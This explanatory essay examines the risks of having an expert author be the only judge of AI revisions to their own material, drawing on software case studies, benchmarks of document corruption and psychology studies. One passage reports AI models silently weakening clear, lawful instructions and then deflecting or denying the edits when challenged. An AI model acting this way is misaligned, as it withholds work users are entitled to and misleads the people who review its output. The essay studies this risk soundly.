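# When the expert who wrote the material is the only judge of an AI's revisions

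## What is the arrangement, and why do teams choose it?

AI systems now revise existing material as well as writing new text. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants) can update a hospital's dosing guideline, a publisher's textbook or a software team's code. The model returns a *revision*, meaning a set of proposed changes, and somebody has to decide which of them to keep. The obvious choice is the expert who wrote the original. An expert who alone makes that decision about their own material is an *author-judge*.

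How the author-judge handles *faults* matters most. A fault is a change that makes the material worse, whether or not anyone notices. The author-judge's reading may be the only check before a fault reaches the people who rely on the material.

An author-judge writes the material, sets the standard of quality, and judges each change against that standard. Setting the standard includes deciding whether a guideline must follow the newest trials or the hospital's own stock of drugs, or how much repetition is acceptable in a textbook. Many institutions keep these three jobs separate. At a scientific journal, for example, researchers write, editors set the criteria, and outside referees advise on whether the work meets them. Auditing and some other professions restrict *self-review*, the evaluation of work that one produced or was responsible for.

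Judging an AI's revisions to your own writing differs a little from plain self-review, because the AI made the changes. But when authors accept or reject a change, they also judge the passage it would replace. Authors who also wrote the AI's instructions, as programmers usually do, contributed to both versions.

### Maintainers ruling on their own projects

The best-documented cases come from open-source software, where the code is public and a *maintainer* decides which changes to *merge*, or accept into the main copy.

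The largest of these cases is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year. In May 2026 he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation added just over a million lines in 11 days.

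Sumner could not properly read a million lines of code in 11 days, so he sampled the output and relied on the project's own test suite, which makes more than a million separate checks. He also instructed other copies of Claude, which saw only the new code, to find what was wrong with it. When every test passed, he tried some commands by hand and then, in his words, "pressed the merge button". The team has found and fixed 19 regressions (things that used to work and stopped working) caused by the rewrite, though there may be others that nobody has noticed. One of the 19 came from a line that looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust. Code inside an assertion always runs in Zig, but the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the released version. A reader who knew the original well could easily miss the difference.

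Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was hardly a neutral judge of Claude's work. He had separate copies of Claude write and review the code because human authors want their code merged, and he expected the model to have the same bias. No such separation applied to Sumner, who designed the process, oversaw it and made the final decision. By his own account, he had decided to merge a few days in, when many of the tests had only begun to pass.

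Mitchell Hashimoto's work on Ghostty, a terminal program he created, is much smaller and closer to the pure arrangement. Hashimoto (2025), *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature*, describes building a new kind of update notice over 16 sessions with an AI agent and about eight hours of his own time. The agent's first attempt at the underlying code worked, but he threw it all away because it combined things he wanted separate. When the agent repeatedly failed to fix a display bug, he moved the notice to another part of the window for the affected layouts. As a rule, he does not ship code he doesn't understand, and he merged the feature after a final review by hand. Much of the standard he applied existed only in his head, and he worked some of it out along the way, since he started with only a vague idea of how the notice should look.

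A maintainer can also choose a standard that leaves little room for taste. Andreas Kling, who founded the web browser Ladybird, used AI agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine into about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, says he decided what to translate, in what order, and what the result should look like. He also required the old and new versions to produce identical output, byte for byte. He found no regressions across 52,898 tests from a standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of the project's own. With a requirement like this, a machine can do most of the judging. A revised dosing guideline can't be checked this way, because it is meant to differ from the old one.

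Ladybird also shows that teams may want clear accountability, a motive that has little to do with speed. In June 2026 the project stopped accepting code from the public, and only maintainers may now introduce changes. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, wanted fewer people to be responsible for what enters the browser. The maintainers are a group rather than a single judge, but the same reasoning applies when one named person approves every change, because everyone knows who is responsible for it.

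### Writing the standard down first

The three jobs can be separated even when the author stays involved. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark (a common test for comparing AI models) based on maintainers' judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Each maintainer defined what "mergeable" means for their project and turned that into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Automated tests and an AI grader then apply the rubric, so the author sets the standard in advance and does not judge each attempt.

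One task shows what an author can contribute that an outsider probably would not. The task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so someone checking only what the program does would have passed the solution. It still fails under the rubric, because a later change to the function could send the first line to one place and leave the rest in another.

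Cognition still checked each author's rubric rather than relying on the author's judgment alone. Lu and colleagues call rubric design "inherently subjective". They had each author try to earn a pass with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid but unusual one to see whether the rubric wrongly failed it. A team lead and a Cognition researcher then reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random subset of the tasks themselves.

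The audits for the benchmark's second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), were stricter. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. A reference solution can differ for harmless reasons, so these percentages don't measure how often the merged code was faulty. But in code that maintainers had already approved, the audits often found overlooked edge cases, and in one project an AI agent found a security hole.

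### The argument for one expert

Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up tests for their AI products, makes the best-known case for giving one person the final say. In a July 2025 answer on hamel.dev, *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?*, he advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single expert as "benevolent dictator" of quality. The expert might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. This avoids conflicts between annotators (the people who label an AI's outputs as good or bad) and keeps committee arguments from stalling decisions. The expert can take advice but leads the process. If a team feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, Husain suspects that the product's scope is too broad.

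Husain also observes, in hamel.dev's 2024 guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, that experts often cannot state their standard beforehand and discover it while judging. He therefore asks for a plain pass or fail on each output, with a written critique detailed enough for a new employee to follow. In hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, he adds that no rubric fully captures what the principal expert knows, and that outside annotators without this background tend to label superficially. Hashimoto's discarded code is an example, since it ran and only someone who knew the project could see why it had to go.

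Husain makes an exception for larger organisations and those that work across several domains, such as a multinational with customers in different cultures. They may need several annotators, and should then measure how much their annotators agree, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. But he thinks one expert is often enough even in larger companies.

Husain's advice comes from consulting practice, and no experiment comparing one judge with several supports it. It is sensible for the teams he describes, which had dashboards full of scores and nobody whose verdict was final. But it only partly supports making the author the judge, because the psychologist in his example judges what a chatbot told a user, not revisions to the psychologist's own writing. His argument supports having the same person set the standard and judge the output. Having that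 person also be the author needs a separate justification.

Appointing one judge avoids conflicts and speeds up decisions, but it also hides disagreement. If two pharmacists would disagree about a change, the change is open to dispute even if nobody asks the second pharmacist. Husain also counts a sense of ownership among the benefits, writing that experts who help to shape an AI product are "more likely to approve of the AI". That is useful to a team that wants its staff to adopt the product, but it also gives the judge a reason to approve the AI's work, which is a problem if the team wants to find out whether that work is any good.

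### 200 changes to a dosing guideline

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacist has written a hospital's dosing guideline, and an AI proposes 200 changes to it. Of these, 180 are sound and 20 are faulty. A faulty change might make a sentence tidier but drop the words "if kidney function is normal".

The pharmacist accepts 171 of the sound changes and refuses 9. She accepts 6 of the faults and refuses 14. The 6 faults she accepts are *wrong acceptances*, and the 9 sound changes she refuses are *wrong rejections*. Her *approval rate*, the share of all proposed changes that she accepts, is (171 + 6) / 200, or 88.5%. Faults make up 6 of the 177 changes that enter the guideline, or 3.4%.

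The hospital knows only that she accepted 177 changes and refused 23. Nobody has marked the faults, so the approval rate is the only one of these figures it can calculate, and very different situations can produce nearly the same rate.

| Situation | Sound changes accepted | Faults accepted | Approval rate | Faults among accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist as described | 171 of 180 | 6 of 20 | 88.5% | 3.4% |
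| She misses every fault | 171 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 95.5% | 10.5% |
| The AI makes no faults, and she is as strict as before | 190 of 200 | none to accept | 95.0% | 0% |
| She accepts 177 changes at random | about 159 of 180 | about 18 of 20 | 88.5% | about 10% |

An approval rate of about 95% can come from a flawless revision or from a judge who catches nothing. A rate of 88.5% is also ambiguous, because a judge who reads carefully and one who picks at random can both produce it, though the guideline has about three times as many faults in the random case.

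The algebra is short. Let *q* be the share of proposed changes that are faults, *a* the share of sound changes that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of faults that she accepts. Then

approval rate = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

For the pharmacist this is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. The hospital observes the left-hand side and wants to know *b*, but it doesn't know *q* or *a* either. More changes of the same sort will only make the estimate of the left-hand side more precise, so the hospital needs another source of information about which changes are faults.

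A lone judge can go wrong in three ways. She may miss a fault, as when the pharmacist reads the tidier sentence and fills in the missing words about kidney function from memory. She may favour one version, keeping a clumsy paragraph because it is hers or taking the AI's because it reads more smoothly. Or she may be inconsistent, rejecting a change in the morning that she would have accepted in the evening. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, found that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level while he judged eight entries to an AI safety contest.

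An expert who misses faults or prefers the AI's wording accepts more revisions that she should reject, while one who prefers her own wording mostly rejects more that she should accept. If her standard varies, she can make both errors, in no pattern that anyone could correct for afterwards. Telling the pharmacist to read more carefully might help her notice the missing words about kidney function, but Schipper, who read seven of his eight reports in one long evening, did not think careful reading could keep a reader's standard consistent.

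## What must the judge catch in an AI's revision, and do authors catch it?

Most faults in an AI's revision are harder to see than a misspelled drug name, which a spellchecker will catch. Current models write fluent, correctly spelled sentences even when the content is wrong, so a sentence with the wrong dose reads just as well as the original.

### What happens to a document's content

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark they built to measure how much of a document survives when people leave the editing to an AI. The benchmark covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

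Tests of this sort are usually expensive, since somebody has to write down what each correctly edited document should look like. Laban and colleagues avoided the expense by pairing every edit with a second edit that reverses it. One of their documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and one pair of edits to it works like this:

1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files by type of expense.
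2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger.
4. The model gets another pair of instructions and applies them to the ledger it has just produced, errors included. This continues for ten pairs, or 20 interactions.

A perfect model would return the original ledger every time. The score after *k* interactions is sim(*s*, *ŝ*), where *s* is the original document and *ŝ* is the version returned after *k*/2 pairs of edits. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the content is intact.

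Each kind of document has its own version of sim. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. No general-purpose similarity measure explained more than a quarter of the variation in the program's scores, and neither did GPT 5.4 when asked to compare the two versions. Judging overall similarity is evidently a poor way to catch an error like the wrong amount of butter.

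After 20 interactions, the three strongest models scored 80.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1% (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 71.5% (GPT 5.4), so they had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled with almost no loss. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for such work in a field if it scores at least 98%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

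The 25% is a poor estimate of what an author-judge faces today. Nobody checked the documents between edits, whereas an author-judge reviews each revision before the next begins. After a single pair of edits, which is closer to that situation, the same three models had lost between 3% and 6%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems add checking steps that the researchers' system lacked. Newer models have also replaced all three. GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7%, and 16 months later GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%. GPT 5.4's successors probably do better still, though no scores for them seem to have appeared.

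The pattern of the losses may hold even after the figures are out of date. The models returned nearly perfect documents in most rounds, then lost ten points or more in a single round. These sudden failures account for about 80% of the total damage. For Claude 4.6 Opus, 14% of runs had one in the first pair of edits and half had one by the tenth. An author who checks the first few revisions closely and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned little about the next one. Stronger models had these failures later and less often, which is an improvement, but the longer run of good revisions may also lead the author to stop checking.

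The type of damage also changes as models improve. Laban and colleagues counted the elements of each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after each pair of edits. They classed any drop in the count as deletion and all other damage as corruption. Weaker models mostly deleted elements, while the strongest mostly kept the right number but got some wrong. The pharmacist's missing words about kidney function would count as corruption. One dosing instruction has lost its condition, but the number of instructions is the same, so counting them wouldn't reveal the error.

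Splitting, merging and sorting material into categories caused more damage than local changes to the wording. Longer documents also suffered more damage. GPT 5.4 ended with 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. A pharmacist who asks an AI to reorder a long guideline should expect more faults than one who asks it to make the sentences in a single chapter clearer.

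Narrow, exact requests lead to different faults. *WordEval* (2026) tests specific operations in Word documents, such as inserting an equation or changing how footnotes are numbered. Claude Opus 5 produced 59 documents that opened properly but were wrong. The requested item had the wrong setting or structure in 43 of them, and only five involved a change in the wrong place or one that nobody had requested. An author who gives such a specific instruction can therefore mostly limit their checking to the item they asked for, which they can't do after an instruction to "improve this section".

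### Meaning that shifts in ordinary prose

An argument is harder to score than a ledger because it has no separate entries and amounts to check. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares AI revisions with the writers' own. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised the essay themselves. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three AI models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku). They tried five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only the necessary corrections, fix only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

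To compare the results, they turned every draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then plotted how far and in which direction each revision had moved from its first draft. The students' revisions moved a short way in many directions, while the AI revisions moved much further, nearly all in the same direction, into a region that contained no essay written by a person. Completing and expanding the essays caused the largest shifts, but the shift was also large when the AI was told to fix only the grammar.

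One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude-haiku, under the grammar-only instruction, reversed the comparison by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition the student never set, that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The reason now counts against the conclusion, but the grammar is fine and most of the student's vocabulary is still there, so a student skimming the paragraph for grammar could easily accept it.

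Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so a large shift on the plot does not prove that an essay now argues for something else. The models also received the expert's comments, which covered content as well as wording, so they may have made some of the changes to follow those comments. But the comments can't be the whole explanation, because the models added even more emotional language without them. Even when told to make only necessary corrections, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the students had and cut 31% to 56% of the pronouns. All three were small, cheap models even at the time, and a stronger model might follow a grammar-only instruction more closely.

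However, stronger models don't always follow instructions. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 current models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as writing up payment terms two parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The two Claude models did it most in legal work, human resources, healthcare operations and finance.

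These percentages come from new drafts, so they don't carry over directly to revisions, but the behaviour could. A pharmacist might tell a model to raise a maximum dose to match a new trial and get back a more cautious figure with no note to explain it. She would have to notice the figure before she could ask about it, and asking helps only somewhat. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' alterations, the model admitted to substituting its own judgement in about three quarters of them. In a fifth, it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

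### Do people miss errors in their own writing?

Many writers believe they can't proofread their own work because they see what they meant to write instead of what is on the page. If they're right, the author is unusually poorly suited to checking a revision.

*Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) describes the best-known evidence, a 1993 study by the psychologists Daneman and Stainton. They had students spend half an hour writing an essay on student life, then planted 24 errors in each essay. The students who proofread the essays all knew that errors had been planted. Those who proofread their own essay found about 70% of the errors. Those who proofread a stranger's essay found about 83%, or about 90% if they had first read a clean copy of it three times.

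So knowing the text helped students proofread someone else's essay but made them worse at proofreading their own. Daneman and Stainton thought that authors, with the essay fresh in memory, read only some of the words and filled in the rest. To test this, they had other students wait two weeks before proofreading. After the wait, authors did as well on their own essays as readers did on a stranger's essay they had seen before. This suggests that authors miss errors because the text is fresh in memory, rather than because they wrote it.

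The experiments were small, with 10 students per group in the first and 20 in the second. The gap in the first was very large, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread among individuals) of about 0.99. Small experiments that find very large effects often overestimate them.

Burgoyne repeated the test with more students and a camera that tracked their eyes. The students typed an essay of about 500 words on student life in 20 minutes. The experimenter corrected their mistakes, and a program added 20 new errors. Ten were misspellings, such as "ane" for "are", and ten were real words in the wrong place, such as "like" for "life". In the first experiment, students proofread either their own essay or another student's about 20 minutes after writing, then switched to the other kind a week later. In the second, half the students also spent five minutes memorising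 a clean copy of the essay they were about to proofread. This was meant to produce the extreme familiarity that Daneman and Stainton had blamed.

| Burgoyne's comparison | Errors found in own essay | Errors found in another's essay | Cohen's *d* (minus = authors did worse) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, same day (63 students) | 88.6% | 83.3% | +0.49 | .059 |
| Experiment 1, a week later (48 students) | 84.1% | 87.7% | −0.42 | .158 |
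| Experiment 2, no memorising (50 students) | 85.4% | 85.6% | −0.02 | .951 |
| Experiment 2, after memorising (50 students) | 82.8% | 88.8% | −0.57 | .051 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant at the .05 level. In the first comparison, authors found about one more of the 20 errors in each essay than other readers did, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Pooling all four gives a *d* of −0.11, a tiny disadvantage for authors, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to +0.35. Burgoyne calculates that reliably detecting an effect that small would take 4,298 participants.

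Burgoyne estimates that his first experiment had a 98% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one from 1993. A moderate effect could have gone undetected, and the last row of the table is what one would expect if extreme familiarity does some harm. Students who had memorised their own essays also read them less thoroughly than students who had memorised someone else's. Their eyes stopped 707 times on average, against 857, and they finished in 163 seconds instead of 197. Both differences are statistically significant.

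The results are compatible with the worry that authors proofread badly when they know a text nearly by heart, but don't support a rule that authors in general are bad proofreaders. A pharmacist who wrote a dosing guideline and uses it every day could know it that well. The two-week wait that helped the students in 1993 wouldn't help her much if she spent that time consulting the guideline.

### New text inside familiar text

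Unlike a typing error, an AI's change can give the author a sentence she has never seen, which could help or hurt her. The pharmacist can't recall the new sentence and skip ahead, and it may strike her as foreign if it uses an adjective or a turn of phrase she never would. She also knows what the guideline is supposed to recommend, so she can check the sentence against that. Burgoyne describes experiments from the 1980s in which the psychologist Levy and colleagues found that readers who already knew a passage caught more errors in it, including wrong words, possibly because they could compare the text with what they remembered. Burgoyne's own results fit this. In the same-day comparison, authors found 89% of the wrong words in their own essays, while other readers found 80%, one of the few significant differences in his data.

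But the sentence also replaces hers and is about the same thing, so she may read her own meaning into it. The risk is probably greatest when the AI changes little. She is likely to read a paragraph carefully if its style is unfamiliar, but if a sentence keeps nearly all of her words and swaps the two sides of a comparison, as claude-haiku's did, she can easily assume she already knows what it says. If so, asking an AI for a light edit reduces the number of faults but makes the remaining ones harder to spot.

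The proofreading experiments probably overstate how many of an AI's faults an author would catch. Burgoyne's experimenters read every essay to make sure that each planted wrong word made its sentence nonsensical, but an AI can delete "if kidney function is normal" from a dosing instruction and the sentence will still make sense. The planted errors were also all substitutions, so the students never had to notice that something was missing. The students knew that there were errors to find, while an author who has come to trust the AI may not be looking for any.

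In his second experiment, the students found 91% of the errors in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 82% of those in grammatical words such as "and", "or" and "of", perhaps because these were shorter. This is worrying for technical documents such as dosing guidelines, where changing "drug A or drug B" to "drug A and drug B" changes the treatment.

Burgoyne compares his planted errors to the unwanted changes that a well-meaning editor sometimes makes to an author's text. An author judging an AI's revisions is in a similar situation, but Burgoyne's students were looking for typing errors. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how AI revisions changed essays, but did not ask the students who wrote them whether they would have noticed. A direct test would give authors AI revisions of their own documents, including both requested and unrequested changes, and record which unrequested changes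 they found.

The closest thing to such a test is another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI as much or as little as they liked. Those who let it write much of the text judged their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI judged theirs, but they were just as satisfied with the result. They were writing from scratch and gave a general impression rather than identifying particular changes. Still, they could tell that something had changed and were content to leave it, so an author who notices an AI's change won't necessarily reject it.

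### Change lists and clean copies

What an author notices also depends on the format of the revision. A *change list* marks every deletion and insertion in the original, as "track changes" does in Word, while a *clean copy* shows only the new version.

Change lists and clean copies suit different faults. A change list shows "if kidney function is normal" crossed out, so the pharmacist can't miss the deletion by filling in the words from memory. In a clean copy, she would have to remember that the condition used to be there, and her familiarity with the text makes it easy to assume that it still is. Similarly, if a dose has been wrongly changed from 200 to 800, the change list shows both numbers, while the clean copy shows only the 800.

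A clean copy is better than a change list for catching faults that no single change reveals. If the AI correctly raises a maximum dose in chapter 2 but leaves the old maximum in a worked example in chapter 5, the change list shows a sound change in chapter 2 and nothing in chapter 5. Someone reading the new guideline from start to finish might notice that the two chapters disagree. They might also notice a gradual change of tone, where each softened sentence is acceptable but the whole chapter ends up less firm than the author intended.

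The author can get a list of changes from software, which compares the two files and marks every difference in the text, or from the AI, whose summary is quicker to read but leaves the author dependent on the AI's account of its own work. The models that altered instructions in AlShikh's tests did not report doing so, and a summary from the same model could easily omit such changes too. But a software comparison that covers only the words will miss the wrong footnote numbering and other faulty settings that made up the largest group of Opus 5's errors in *WordEval*.

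A change list also stops being useful once the AI has rewritten most of the text. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much word frequencies changed during revision, on a scale where unchanged text scores zero. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by claude-haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.48, and many by gpt-5-mini scored above 0.7. At that level, change-tracking software tends to mark a whole paragraph as deleted and a new one as inserted, so the author has to compare the two by eye.

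A long list of changes is hard to check carefully even when every change is small. If the pharmacist spends 20 seconds on each of the 200 changes to her guideline, she needs a little over an hour. If the AI also makes 800 harmless wording changes, she needs five and a half hours at the same pace. Only one change in 50 is then a fault, instead of one in ten, so she will probably speed up.

One remedy is to limit what the AI may change. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for scientific manuscripts that gives the model the text with numbered lines and a short note about a defect. The model must reply with a single edit that names the lines it will replace. Software then checks that the manuscript still compiles into a finished document and that the edit agrees with the record of the experiments. All other lines stay the same, so the author has only a few lines to read.

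Giving a model editing tools does not achieve this. When Laban and colleagues let four models edit files with tools and code, the models often wrote out whole files anyway, and their final scores were about six points lower on average than without tools. A short edit can also be wrong. *PatchWrite* includes an example of a citation that fits the description of a method but is wrong in a sentence about accuracy. A list of changes would show the author that citation, but only someone who knows the sources would see the problem, so the manuscript's author has an advantage here over an outside reader.

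Change lists also encourage authors to treat each change as a separate decision, which is not always safe. Suppose one change defines "reduced dose" as half the standard dose, and another, three chapters later, replaces "half the standard dose" with "reduced dose". Both changes are sound, but if the pharmacist accepts the second and refuses the first, her guideline will use a term it never defines. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI edits to office documents, leaves a version of this problem to future work. It proposes a test in which software would have to remove one approved change, keep another, and update whatever depends on them. Until software can do that reliably, the pharmacist has to do it herself. With 177 changes accepted and 23 refused, the guideline she is about to issue differs from both her draft and the AI's revision, and nobody has read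 it from beginning to end.

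## Do authors favour their own wording or the AI's?

Once the author notices a change, she has to choose between her own wording and the AI's. Research on how people value their own work suggests that she will refuse changes she ought to accept, but research on AI writing tools suggests that she will prefer the AI's version and approve it too easily.

A bias towards either wording affects how many sound changes an author accepts as well as how many faults. Suppose the pharmacist grew more attached to her guideline and refused a further 10% of both the sound changes and the faults. She would keep out two more faults but lose 18 more improvements. If she instead came to favour the AI, and accepted half of the sound changes and half of the faults that she now refuses, she would gain four or five improvements and let in seven more faults.

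### Attachment to one's own work

People who make something tend to value it more than others do. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named this tendency after the furniture company whose customers assemble what they buy. They had 52 students either assemble a plain black storage box or inspect an identical ready-made one, and then bid for it. They drew a price at random, and any student whose bid reached that price paid it and kept the box. Bidding low therefore couldn't reduce what a student paid, only the chance of buying the box. Builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents.

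A second experiment compared makers' valuations with outsiders'. Volunteers folded a paper frog or crane from printed instructions and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Outsiders, who didn't know who had folded the pieces, bid 5 cents for them. They bid 27 cents for frogs and cranes by experienced folders, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued an expert's. The researchers also asked 14 more students to guess what others at their university would bid for their cranes. The guesses averaged 21 cents, close to the 19 cents the students bid themselves, so they apparently expected others to value the cranes as they did. An author who overvalues a paragraph may likewise think she is simply judging its quality. If so, telling her to put her feelings aside won't help much.

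Effort alone did not produce the effect. Students who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Those who had to take their own set apart again bid 43 and 29 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had to stop two steps before finishing a storage box bid 59 cents for it, while those who finished bid $1.46. If the same holds for writing, an author should be more attached to a guideline already in use than to a half-written draft. She might also become attached to the AI's version if she works as hard on it as Hashimoto did on his update notice.

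The experiments used cheap objects, and a bid measures how much someone wants to keep a thing. A person can want to keep a paper crane they know is crooked. The experiments make attachment a plausible reason for refusing sound changes, but they don't show that makers overlook specific defects.

### Discounting other people's advice

A proposed change is also a kind of advice, and psychologists have measured how far people follow advice. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

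weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of a participant who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then learns that an adviser said 1830. If she settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's date, so the weight she gives the advice is 20/75, or 0.27. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. If she had averaged the two dates, she would have been within two years of the right answer, 1869.

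In Yaniv's first study, 30 students each answered 15 such questions, and the average weight was also 0.27. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy, and their advisers were other students who were about as accurate as they were, so they would have done better to move almost halfway toward the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger had earlier called this underuse of advice *egocentric discounting* in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Across 129 samples with more than 17,000 participants, the average weight is somewhat higher, at 0.39, and it rises to 0.48 when participants believe the advice is of high quality.

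Knowledgeable people discounted the advice more. Yaniv divided the students in each study by how accurate their first estimates were. In a second study, with 48 students, he also varied how far the advice was from each student's own answer.

| Yaniv's second study | Weight of near advice | Weight of intermediate advice | Weight of distant advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
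| Less knowledgeable students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

An expert who judges an AI's changes this way will be hardest on those that depart furthest from what she wrote. A large change may be a mistake, but it may also be a correct update, such as a new maximum dose from a trial she hasn't read. She will accept small changes more readily, and she is also most likely to overlook them.

Yaniv's explanation for the discounting is that people have access to their own reasons but not to the adviser's. The pharmacist remembers that she chose 200 mg because the hospital stocks 200 mg tablets, but the AI may give no reason for suggesting 250 mg. The explanation also accounts for the difference between the groups, since people who know more about a subject can recall more reasons for their own answer.

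Yaniv considers and rejects two other explanations, general vanity and commitment to a past decision. Vanity would not explain why people who knew less gave the advice more weight. His students also had little to be committed to, because they answered in private, did not have to justify their answers and could change a date without embarrassment. The pharmacist, however, has colleagues who use the guideline, her name may be on it, and accepting a correction can mean admitting that it was wrong. Commitment could well make her discount corrections more, even though it played no part in Yaniv's study.

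Some discounting is reasonable, since an expert who knows her hospital better than the AI does should give her own view more weight. Yaniv's students also had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In a third study, where half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it, the more knowledgeable students gave the helpful advice weights of 0.27 to 0.33 and the unhelpful advice 0.18 to 0.29. Discounting also did little harm, because most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. Adding 0.17 to every weight in the first study, enough to bring the average up to the best value, would have reduced the errors by only another 3% to 6%.

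A participant estimating a date can move a quarter of the way towards the adviser's estimate, but an author must either accept or refuse a new warning in a guideline. The experiments therefore don't show how someone who gives advice a weight of 0.2 would make that choice. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so a single memorable fault might make an author suspicious of an AI whose changes are mostly sound.

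### Writers who preferred the AI's version

Most people preferred an AI's paragraph to their own in a study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*. Attachment and discounting alone would predict the opposite. The researchers asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and expanded these into a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's full paragraph. The researchers told the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

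The writers preferred the AI's version in 63% of 4,503 cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor.

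The researchers then had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without telling them that an AI might be involved. The main analysis excluded AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, so it covers text that writers were willing to use. Compared with the writers' own paragraphs, the AI versions made the writers seem more politically extreme (by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (by 7.4), more hopeful and less angry. Readers also found the AI text clearer (by 9.0) and much more informative (by 22.7). The odds that readers gave a writer a higher rating for education were about five times as great with the AI versions, and the odds of a higher rating for income were about four times as great.

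Röttger and colleagues compared the readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that the AI's help had made the impressions less accurate. This suggests that the AI was not simply expressing the writers' views better than they could. The writers also did not want all of these shifts. When asked how acceptable various effects of AI help would be, they rated clearer writing 80.8 out of 100 on average, but seeming more politically extreme only 35.0.

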